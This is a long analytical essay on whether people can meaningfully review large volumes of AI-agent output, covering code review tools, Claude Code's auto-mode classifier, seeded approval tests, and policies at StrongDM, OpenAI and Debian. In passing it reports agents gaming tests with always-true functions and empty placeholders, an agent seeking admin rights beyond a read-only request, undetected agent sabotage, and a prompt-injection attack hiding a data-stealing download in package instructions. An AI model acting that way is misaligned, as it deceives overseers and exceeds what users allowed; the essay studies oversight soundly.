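The 2,000 lines do not all need the same kind of reading. CodeRabbit's tool groups the related parts of a change and puts the groups in reading order. Cognition's tool also recognises code that has only moved, which GitHub shows as a deletion and an addition. For the pump program, software can confirm that the 600 moved lines are unchanged. The reviewer can then read the 200 lines of new behaviour in half an hour and spend the rest of the hour on the most important tests.

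In a stricter version, the author submits the groups as separate pull requests. A reviewer can then refuse the new settings without holding up the sensor code, so she is less likely to approve a doubtful part for the sake of the rest.

Splitting can also hide a mistake in how two parts work together. In the pump program, one group of changes keeps the last reading on the screen until the sensor software reports a fault, which is sensible on its own. Another group contains the sensor software, which reads the new sensor correctly but never reports a fault. A reviewer who looks at each group separately may approve both, so someone still has to check how they behave together.

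### What Microsoft developers rated most useful

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 Microsoft developers and surveyed another 2,590 in July and August 2026. Three of the four authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. In one part of the survey, about 640 developers marked the strategies they had used or seen others use, and chose the two most helpful. The table shows some of the 14 strategies.

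| Strategy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
| Teams write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management rewards or encourages review | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready before anyone requests a review | 41% | 15% |
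| The system blocks changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| Reviewers learn how the author used AI and understood the change | 18% | 10% |
| Tools or processes rank the pull requests by priority | 17% | 8% |

The developers favour much of what the optimists propose. The two highest-rated strategies move work to the author and explain the purpose of a change. When asked separately about AI review, developers again rated a check before human review highest, and 69% had used or seen one. Size limits ranked lower, but few developers had experience with them, and more than half of those who did put them among their two favourites.

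Some useful strategies don't involve better tools. When the researchers asked how developers divided their attention, the three leading answers were choosing what to look at within a change, setting aside more time for review, and reviewing a smaller part of the codebase. Their ratings were too close to rank. Critics of human confirmation would also recommend more time and a narrower scope.

These are opinions about helpfulness, as Newman and colleagues acknowledge, and only 9% of recipients answered the survey. Developers may find a tool helpful because it makes review faster or less tedious, even if it doesn't help them catch more errors. The developers who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up with the volume of changes.

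### Different errors

The optimists' case depends on the reviewing system making different mistakes from the system that wrote the output. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, of which 70 are slips and 30 come from misunderstanding the task. An AI reviewer that catches 80% of both kinds leaves 20 for the person. An AI reviewer that shares the agent's misunderstandings catches 80% of the slips but none of the rest, and leaves 44. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats two checks. The remaining mistakes are also harder for the person to catch, because most of them look correct to both systems and come with a favourable report.

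The silent sensor is a mistake of this kind. If the AI reviewer infers the intended behaviour from the agent's tests, it will conclude that the program works. The same risk exists within a review tool. Maddila and colleagues used one model, Claude Opus 4.5, both to infer the developer's intent and to choose the code that deserves attention, so one misunderstanding could distort both.

CodeRabbit, the company that published Gubitosa's article, argues that the system that writes the code should not decide whether it is safe to release. The advice is sensible, but it also favours CodeRabbit, which sells independent reviewers. Cognition sells both the coding agent and the reviewer. Buying the agent and the reviewer from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors, since their models may have learned from much the same code. Some developers interviewed by Newman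 and colleagues had noticed that several AI reviewers, or several passes by one, sometimes caught the same problems.

### Time to think

The other assumption is that people use the time they save to think harder about what remains. In the example, the tools cut the reading from five hours to about one. The reviewer could use the other four hours to ask what the operators need when a sensor fails, but her manager could instead send her four more changes to review.

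Of the Microsoft developers who answered questions about AI review, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. They reported helpful strategies for the other severe problems with AI review, but none for over-reliance. Agarwal and colleagues also list an objection to the division of labour optimists hope for, in which AI checks the lines of code and people check the intent. A team that never reads the lines may gradually stop understanding its own program, even if every reviewer is attentive.

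A company may also use the tools to remove the reviewer. Meta's system lets developers confirm that their own changes are correct and release them without a colleague's prior review if the drift score is low and the tool highlights nothing. Maddila and colleagues attribute no defects to changes released this way, but the company later reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Cognition's documentation for Devin Review, the tool that keeps a person reading, also lists an "Autoapprover" that is in testing and available only to some accounts.

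Designers can try to keep reviewers thinking. Newman and colleagues suggest that tools should signal how uncertain they are, because pointing reviewers to particular places may make them worse at finding defects elsewhere. They also cite Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who recommend mechanisms that force reviewers to engage critically. For the pump program, a tool could ask the reviewer to write down what should happen when a sensor fails before showing her the AI's findings. That would use up some of the time the tool saved, and a manager who bought it for speed might turn the question off.

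## The case for automatic checks or limits on output instead of approving everything

Better review tools still leave a person approving each output. Some people agree with the critics about the problem but doubt that these tools will solve it. One group of them would let software check individual outputs while people set the goals, rules and tests. Another would keep a responsible person for every output and produce only as much as that person can review. Newman and colleagues note that much of this argument comes from vendors, standards bodies and social media accounts, and that the evidence may not apply to ordinary software work.

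### Automatic approval of an agent's actions

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked its users for permission by default. Since 14 August, new sessions on several subscription plans have started in "auto mode", in which software decides whether to grant permission. On 22 October, Anthropic said that most of its Claude apps would follow a week later.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. They may pay more attention to a plan than to one command among dozens, although plans may also contain more to object to. The paper also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Without automatic checks, the agent's actions would often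 go unchecked for these users.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that checks an agent's actions automatically. Actions that only read files go ahead, as do edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo those edits later. A separate AI model judges everything else. It receives the user's instructions and the proposed action but not the agent's explanation, so a persuasive but wrong justification cannot affect its decision. A fast first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass rechecks what the first one blocked. When the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

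In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, but the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the attempt because the role went far beyond the request. This kind of check resembles the technical control function preferred over a human supervisor in TR 5469, except that the controller is itself a language model.

Anthropic reports that auto mode caught far more planted dangerous commands than paid testers did, but the company is comparing it with a typical user. It concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice is consistent with the case for auto mode, because someone who gets three approval requests a week can take each one seriously. Anthropic therefore does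 not offer the automatic check as a replacement for confirmation where an error would do the most damage.

With auto mode, people no longer approve each step, but they may still approve the result. At Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, agents work in auto mode and engineers review the finished pull requests. According to Anthropic, adopters on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests with auto mode, so reviewers have more to read. Anthropic benefits commercially when its agent can work longer without stopping.

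The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour. But he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's figures, and he describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. In this attack, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, using a tool that secretly steals data, and the command looks like ordinary preparation. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, so that a wrong decision matters less, whether a person or the software makes it.

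### Code that nobody has to read

In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, Justin McCarthy (2026), co-founder of the security software company StrongDM, lists two rules for its AI team: "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". People write specifications, and agents write code until it passes the checks.

Ordinary tests turned out to be a poor check. The agents took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returns "true", which passes a narrow test and does nothing useful. The team therefore writes scenarios, which describe what a user does and should get, and often stores them where the agents cannot rewrite them. A language model judges the runs, and the team calculates a score that it calls satisfaction:

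*satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs*

StrongDM built working copies of outside services such as Slack and Google Drive so that it could run enough scenarios. It can run thousands an hour on these copies, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

This method can provide a failure rate with a known margin of error, which human reviewers seldom do. If 3,000 independent runs produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. This bound applies only to situations like those in the scenarios, and it assumes that the language model judges the results correctly. If nobody at the pump plant writes a scenario in which the sensor stops sending data, even a million successful runs will not reveal the frozen reading on the screen.

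OpenAI's experiment was less strict about review. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that built a product for internal use in five months without writing any code by hand. The company's coding agent, Codex, produced about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests. People may review the pull requests but don't have to. Codex checks its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until those agents have no more objections.

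A million lines in 1,500 pull requests is an average of about 670 lines per request. Each engineer merged an average of 3.5 requests a day, so reading everything at 400 lines an hour would have taken nearly six hours a day. They instead spent their time writing down the product's design, turning rules about its structure into automatic checks, and giving the agents access to the running program and its logs. When an agent failed, the engineers asked what information or tool it lacked.

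Lopopolo also reports that Codex copied weak patterns from the existing code, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up. Background agents now look for such patterns and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. He does not know whether the design of a program written entirely by agents will stay coherent over years, and he warns that other teams should not expect the same results without similar investment. A commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, also called *Harness Engineering*, suggests that such a system should direct human input to where it matters most and need not try to eliminate it.

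The OpenAI team lets most changes through with few obstacles because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This policy is reasonable for an internal product whose users can report a fault and get it fixed the same day. The pump's shutdown code is different because the first sign of a fault may be an accident.

### The Bun port

A rewrite of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, shows how much faster code can be produced than read. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, not counting comments. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how he used Claude to translate it into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a vendor's account of its own product.

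Reading speed depends on the code and the reader, so the table gives the time for three assumed speeds. The middle one is the 400 lines an hour used for the pump program. The right-hand column is for a million lines because the pull request with the Rust version added more than that.

| Lines read per hour | Hours for 535,496 lines | Hours for 1,000,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,677 | 5,000 |
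| 400 | 1,339 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 535 | 1,000 |

Eleven days contain 264 hours, counting nights. At 400 lines an hour, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 33 weeks to read as many lines as the original program contains, and more than a year to read the million lines. The median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues spends 6 to 10 hours a week on review. At eight hours a week, reading the equivalent of the original program alone would take over three years. Claude's peak output was about 1,300 lines a minute, and a full-time reader would need almost five weeks to read one hour of output at that rate.

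Sumner read selectively. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate typical patterns, checked the resulting guide himself, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. During the port he read the agents' outputs for signs of trouble and changed their instructions when something went wrong. When he asked at one point for code that would compile (translate into a runnable program), some agents replaced the difficult functions with empty placeholders. He gave the AI reviewers a new rule instead of correcting the code by hand.

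Two other copies of Claude checked each piece of code line by line. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. They found, for example, code that released the same memory twice, although it had compiled and looked plausible. Withholding the author's reasoning keeps reviewers from adopting its mistakes, but reviewers built on the same model may still share the author's blind spots.

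The strongest check was probably Bun's test suite, which contains about a million assertions, or individual checks of the program's behaviour. The suite is written in TypeScript, a different language from either version, so the same tests could run on both. In the first complete run, tests failed in 972 files. Two days later they failed in 23, and eventually the tests passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

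Few projects have a check this good. The old program defined the correct output for the new one, and programmers had built up the tests before the port began. The pump-monitoring change had no such reference because nobody had specified what the screen should show when the new sensor stopped sending data.

Bun's Zig version still had crashes and memory leaks, even though it ran this suite on every change and was constantly tested with automated random inputs. Sumner moved to Rust because of these faults, since its compiler rejects many memory errors without anyone having to write a test. This protection does not cover code marked "unsafe", which the port still contains and Sumner plans to reduce.

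Willison (2026) found on 19 July that Claude Code was already using the Rust version of Bun, on what he believed were millions of devices, though that version had not yet appeared in a regular Bun release. He quoted Sumner's comment that "Boring is good". The uneventful switch is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that there are no rare faults. A fair comparison with the Zig version would need a count of the defects found since the switch, and nobody appears to have published one.

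### A responsible person for every output

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's rules invert the way society assigns responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is not ready for this. Those who favour limits argue that somebody must understand an output well enough to answer for it, so nobody should submit more than they can understand.

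Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, voted on generative AI in August 2026. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records eight competing proposals. The winning text neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI. Under this text, contributors should understand, review and test AI output before submitting it, and uploading it without appropriate human review is inconsistent with Debian's practices. Anyone planning large-scale automated changes should discuss them with the project first, and a person must remain accountable for the process.

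The text does not limit the number or size of contributions or require a second reviewer, and it leaves disclosure of AI use voluntary. Any limit it creates comes from requiring contributors to understand their own submissions.

A proposal to ban AI-assisted contributions lost to "none of the above" by 257 votes to 144. Another proposal would have barred AI output from direct contributions but let people use AI for research and criticism. Its supporters argued that people who use AI to produce material often leave the extra checking to others, which erodes trust within the project. That proposal narrowly beat "none of the above" but lost to the winning text by 251 votes to 139.

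Some projects are stricter. The ban's proposer drew on the decision by the developers of Loupe, an image viewer for the GNOME desktop, to stop accepting contributions made with generative AI. The proposal to bar AI output cited the policies of the Rust language and the GCC compiler collection as its inspiration. Refusing AI contributions protects reviewers from having to handle large numbers of them, but it also turns away careful contributors who have checked every line.

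According to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, every AI-generated change needs a human owner, and a developer's approval should mean that the developer has reviewed and understood the change. A favourable AI review is not a substitute. Guidance from Defra, the UK's environment department, is even harder to reconcile with auto mode. It requires a human approval step between an AI model and anything that runs a command, writes to a database or merges code, and a second reviewer for security-critical parts.

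OWASP, like Debian, sets no cap on volume. This is a weakness in both texts, because making someone responsible for output does not give them time to read it. A developer who skims 2,000 lines a day and signs for them formally complies with the rule but takes the blame for any error, like Elish's crash-absorbing operator. An effective rule would need to set a numerical limit on volume.

For the team in the earlier example, that number would be 200 outputs a week. At that limit, 0.4 serious errors get through each week, compared with 28 at 2,000 outputs, but the team gives up 1,800 outputs.

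### What nobody thought to test

The best objection to automatic checks is that they catch only the errors someone thought to test for, while a person reading the code can notice a problem nobody expected. Suppose the team keeps its 2,000 outputs and replaces the hurried reviewer with automatic checks. Of the 40 serious errors, 30 are of a kind somebody anticipated, and the checks stop 95% of those but miss the other ten.

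*errors let through = 30 × 0.05 + 10 = 11.5 a week*

That is much better than 28, but far more than the 0.4 under the limit. The automatic checks also let through more errors per output, about one in 170 compared with one in 500 under the limit. Even perfect checks for the anticipated errors would leave ten errors a week. These numbers are invented, and a team with an old program to copy, as Bun had, might anticipate nearly every error.

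The problem gets worse if the agent writes the tests. OWASP warns that agents delete failing tests, weaken them, or write tests that treat a bug as correct behaviour, and says that tests from the agent that wrote the code give no independent assurance. It wants people to write the tests for security-critical functions. StrongDM's separate scenarios partly solve this, since an agent cannot weaken scenarios it cannot change, but they do not help with hazards that their writers overlooked.

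Defenders of automatic checks can reply that reviewers also overlook things and get tired, while a test, once written, applies to every later output. After each failure, the team can add a test for it. This works well when failures are frequent and harmless enough to learn from, but not for a plant's shutdown system, where the team has to find the missing test before a failure occurs.

### Limits under competition

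The best objection to limits is that competition pushes companies to loosen them. A software company that reads everything may lose customers to one that releases ten times as much, and a manager who sees this happen will probably raise the limit. Newman and colleagues found signs of such pressure within Microsoft. Of the developers who compared their work with the time before AI-assisted programming, 42% felt more pressure to review quickly and 13% felt less. One interviewee mentioned being expected to merge three pull requests a week.

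Debian's members chose a text without a cap, although Debian should be one of the easiest places to keep one, because its contributors are volunteers and its reputation rests on stability. Several of the losing proposals raised doubts that anyone could enforce a strict rule. One called a ban unenforceable, and the proposal for a ban relied on contributors' good faith. AI-written text is hard to recognise, and a contributor who claims to have understood a change may not have read it. A maintainer can ask questions about the code, but that takes time from the person the rule was meant to protect.

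Teams can have reasons other than competition to exceed a limit. Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year to port Bun by hand, and could not have released security fixes or new features during that time. If he had insisted on reading every line of an AI port, he would probably have kept the Zig version and its memory errors. A limit on output also limits repairs, and the calculation for the team with 200 outputs does not count any old faults that the other 1,800 would have removed.

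Defenders of limits can answer that competition undermines voluntary limits more easily than legal ones. Airlines compete, but regulators cap the hours their pilots may fly, and obeying the cap doesn't put an airline at a disadvantage if its rivals have to obey it too. An authority that licenses hazardous plants could similarly require an operator to show that its reviewers have enough hours for the AI output they approve. Such a rule would be much harder to impose on open-source projects, whose contributors work in many countries and often have no employer.

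## Do people notice a dangerous request among routine ones?

Whether to keep people as approvers, give them less to approve or replace them with automatic checks depends partly on how often a person stops a dangerous request that arrives among harmless ones. An experimenter can measure this with a seeded test, by secretly placing a known error among ordinary items and counting how many people catch it. Approval logs are not enough, because nobody knows how many of the approved requests were dangerous. Anthropic published a large seeded test in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

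### One planted command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

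Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier, the AI model that judges actions in place of the user, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including all but six of those that people had refused. With this many testers, chance could have moved the human figure by only about two percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is whether the figure applies outside the test.

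Testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue within the session seems to explain this decline, but it accounts for only a small part of the dangerous approvals, because testers who had seen few prompts already let through about 83% of the commands. They may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work.

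Part of the decline may also arise because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt than testers who read. The quick clickers would probably have missed the command at the fifth prompt too. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when to plant the command, or how many testers encountered it late.

### Someone else's code, and a blatant danger

Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product that did better in it. It chose to measure auto mode against a typical user, and it chose the commands, which it describes only as clearly dangerous, so outsiders cannot judge how clear the danger was.

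The test environment could bias the result in either direction. Testers may take less care than a developer working on the company's own database, because they lose nothing by approving a destructive command and may reasonably assume that a paid study would not let them destroy anything. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, and the testers still missed most of the commands.

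Testing only blatant dangers probably favours the classifier. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation of auto mode, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. A user who said "clean up the PR", for example, had not agreed to overwrite the project's history. People who supervise their own agents know what they meant, but that helps little when a command is dangerous whatever the user wanted.

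The same 52 cases also show that people notice some dangerous requests in real work, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Such a collection cannot show how many similar actions employees approved.

Willison points out that the classifier still let 11% of the planted commands through. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the human half of the experiment, but other researchers have tested the classifier. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave it deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not.

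### Commands and plans

In Anthropic's usage data, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. This may mean that people pay attention to decisions that are rare and large, and timing may be part of the reason. Users see a plan before the work begins, when they are still thinking about what the agent should do, whereas a permission request interrupts them while they are doing something else.

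Plans also give users more reasons to object. A developer may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as an unfamiliar library or an inconvenient order of steps. If this is common, users could reject 39% of plans and still miss a dangerous step in one as readily as they miss a dangerous command. Testing this would require planting a dangerous step in a plan.

Approvers may also miss dangerous requests because prompts show them too little. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and lists of changed lines show the approver much more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and people's files. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without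 asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give them enough information to decide. A prompt may show the name of a script, for example, without showing what the script will do. If poor information causes the misses, asking less often will not help much.

The 97% approval rate also leaves out many actions that nobody looks at because they never trigger a permission request. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of them, 48% of active users, had rules so broad that they allow almost anything. Anthropic had earlier reported an approval rate of 93%. Better models or changes in what Claude Code asks about could explain the rise as well as growing carelessness could.

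Most independent evidence on everyday habits is self-reported. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Many developers who check an agent's code carefully therefore seem to approve some of its requests without similar care.

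Sixty-five of the respondents worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure people or interrupt operations. For six of the seven types of action, they reported skipping close review more often than the other developers did. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve without looking (70% compared with 43%), and heavier use of agents did not fully explain the gap. Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and a survey platform, so these percentages may not hold for developers in general. But the survey gives a plant manager no reason to assume that working near a hazard makes people read the prompts.

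People approve prompts for different reasons. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful with familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure, so repeated approval doesn't necessarily mean they trusted the agent more. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people, only three said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them.

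### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's other comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. The sessions came only from accounts whose owners allow such use of their data. An AI model graded the severity of any harm in each session, from 0 for a reversible action in the user's own workspace to 10 for irreversible damage to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database counts as 7. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

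Unrequested harm at level 7 or above occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level the company tested. Unlike the experiment, this comparison covers real work with real consequences, but it cannot show that auto mode caused the difference.

Users chose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval because they work on live systems, where there is more to damage. The selection of flagged sessions could also produce the gap by itself. In a hypothetical case, each mode has 10,000 sessions, ten of which involve serious unrequested harm, so the two modes are equally safe. If the safety systems flag 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harm rates among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, the same as the published percentages. Auto mode sessions might be flagged more often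 because they run longer and contain more that looks suspicious. The number of harmful sessions per 1,000 sessions in each mode, flagged or not, would be more informative.

The grading has a similar weakness. If the grader and auto mode's classifier miss the same kinds of harm, the grader will not count such harm when the classifier lets it through. Anthropic does not report whether the grader could identify which mode a session had used, or whether people checked its grades.

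### Older findings on warnings and rare targets

People were ignoring computer warnings long before AI agents existed. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt, covering 25.4 million displayed warnings, in which people clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. Doctors who prescribe through hospital software also often override its alerts about drug interactions. These overrides are not always mistakes, since a badly configured website can trigger a browser warning and the doctor may already have considered the interaction. But frequent false alarms teach people that warnings seldom matter. A permission prompt is an even weaker signal because it routinely appears for harmless actions and does not indicate that anything is wrong.

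People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even without such false alarms. Researchers have found this prevalence effect in radiology and airport baggage screening since the early 2000s. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses experiments first reported in 2021, in which students judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. The students knew in advance what share of the images would be cancerous. When it was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. As the share rose, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

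Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, explains why. In this model, every request gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Dangerous requests look more suspicious on average, but some harmless ones look worse than some dangerous ones. The reviewer therefore needs a threshold. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, the reviewer should refuse when the impression is more likely to come from a dangerous request than from a harmless one by at least this factor:

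*evidence needed = (harmless requests ÷ dangerous requests) × (cost of a wrong refusal ÷ cost of a miss)*

If both errors are equally bad, the factor is 1 when half of all requests are dangerous and 99 when one in 100 is. The table shows the results under the same assumption if impressions are normally distributed and dangerous requests look two standard deviations more suspicious on average.

| Share of requests that are dangerous | Evidence needed | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests refused |
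|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 9 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.7% | under 0.001% |

The reviewer is equally able to tell dangerous requests from routine ones in every row. Detection falls sharply because, when danger is rare, refusing on moderate suspicion is nearly always wrong. The 46% in the second row is close to the students' 49%, but the distance of two standard deviations is an assumption, and another value would change the figures in the column.

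The harm from a miss can offset the rarity of dangerous requests. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a wrong refusal, the factor for one dangerous request in 100 falls from 99 to about 1. The reviewer then catches 84% again, but also refuses about 16 harmless requests for every dangerous one that arrives. An organisation would normally want this lower threshold. Individual approvers, who bear the interruption but seldom the damage, have reason to demand more evidence before they refuse. The testers in Anthropic's experiment bore none of the damage, so the model predicts that they would catch very little, and developers with their own systems at stake may catch more than 13.6%.

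The model also allows another explanation for the drop from 17% to 5%. A tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect another, and may look less closely without being tired. A break would not change that expectation, but a visible problem might. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people who supervised AI agents, visible failures sometimes prompted participants to check more deeply, though the effect did not always last. Participants often ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the specific evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

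Epping and colleagues tried to shift people's expectations on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images. The researchers mixed in practice images and told participants whether they had labelled those correctly. When half of the practice images showed cancerous cells instead of 20%, participants missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. The same could be done for permission requests by mixing dangerous test requests into ordinary work and telling approvers when they miss one. Approvers would probably also refuse more harmless requests.

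Adding more approvers is less promising. When cancerous cells were rare, the majority vote of seven students missed more of them than one student did, because when each person usually misses a cell, the majority misses it even more often. A rule that any single refusal stops the action works better. If three approvers each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, at least one would refuse in 1 − 0.864³ = 35% of cases, so about two in three dangerous commands would still get through. In practice, the three would probably catch fewer, since people with the same expectations tend to miss the same things.

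### Tests in which danger was common

If rarity is a large part of the problem, people should do much better when danger is frequent and they are looking for it. A browser game in which players approved or denied an AI agent's commands against the clock gives a rough test. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, by the game's creator, reports on more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players caught about two-thirds of them. They caught 88% of the obviously destructive commands but only 65% of those that tried to access files outside the agent's task.

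The creator stresses that real threats are much rarer, and the players chose to play a game about spotting them. Still, the contrast between 88% here and 13.6% in the seeded test suggests that many of the testers could have recognised an obviously dangerous command if they had expected one. The players' vigilance also led to false alarms, such as blocking a routine deletion of generated files 45% of the time.

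*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the only preregistered experiment among these studies of agents. In it, 113 people with no software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, a trip and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. One group of 34 people approved or denied every action and blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones.

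| Test | What participants knew | Dangerous or excessive items | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| scalex.dev game | That some commands were threats | About 34% | 66% |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | That the study concerned work with an AI assistant | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Students' judgements, Epping and colleagues | The share of cancerous cells | 10% | 49% |
| Anthropic's testers | That someone was evaluating them | One per session | 14% |

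Detection falls as the items become rarer, but the participants, tasks and kinds of error also differ between rows. The overreach in Yan's experiment was not always harmful. In the group that judged every action, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while only 21% let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling. Some approvals therefore reflected what participants wanted rather than lapses.

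*Coding With "Enemy"* is closer to real work. More than 100 developers each spent about five hours on a coding task with an AI agent, and 94% of them failed to detect the agent's sabotage.

Yan also tested whether fewer prompts make people more careful. In another group, a model handled eight harmless actions automatically, so seven of the remaining ten prompts concerned overreach. These 44 participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and received about 11 prompts each instead of 18. It approved 67% of the overreaching actions it was asked about, but this figure is not directly comparable because participants mostly saw the kinds of action for which they had chosen "ask". Participants may have relied on the filter or on their own rules to protect them.

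These groups were small, and the simulated day was too short for fatigue to build up or for people to learn that danger is rare. It had 18 actions and took about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires. The results therefore do not refute the claim that hundreds of prompts wear people down, but they are evidence against the assumption that reducing the number of prompts is enough to restore attention.

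*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result with a model of a reviewer who tires. In the model, safety is highest when the system sends the reviewer only some of the agent's actions, because every routine request uses up attention needed for a dangerous one. The best number to send depends on how fast the reviewer tires, which the modellers did not measure in people. The seeded test gives two figures for estimating this, 17% early and 5% late, but reviewers who clicked quickly may account for part of that drop.

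## What happens to code review when AI multiplies output

Code review is the best-documented form of human confirmation because code-hosting systems log who approved each change and what they wrote about it. Since 2025 these logs have covered organisations whose output grew much faster than their staff.

### What code review is for

In code review, a developer submits a pull request, and one or more colleagues read it, comment on particular lines, wait for revisions, and approve or reject it. The practice descends from code inspection, a formal procedure in which people with assigned roles met to go through a program. Newman and colleagues list the goals of review as finding defects, improving the code, passing on knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and sharing ownership of the program. Agarwal and colleagues add training newcomers and controlling what enters the codebase.

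Only the first goal corresponds directly to the catch rate, but the others affect it later. An engineer who has reviewed the pump program for years knows why its alarms wait 5 seconds, so she is more likely to object when a change makes them wait 60. If she stops reading the code, she may be worse at noticing such a change next year, even if nothing harmful gets past her this year.

### A company told to double its output

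In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The company put no limit on their use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

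The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with at least one review comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

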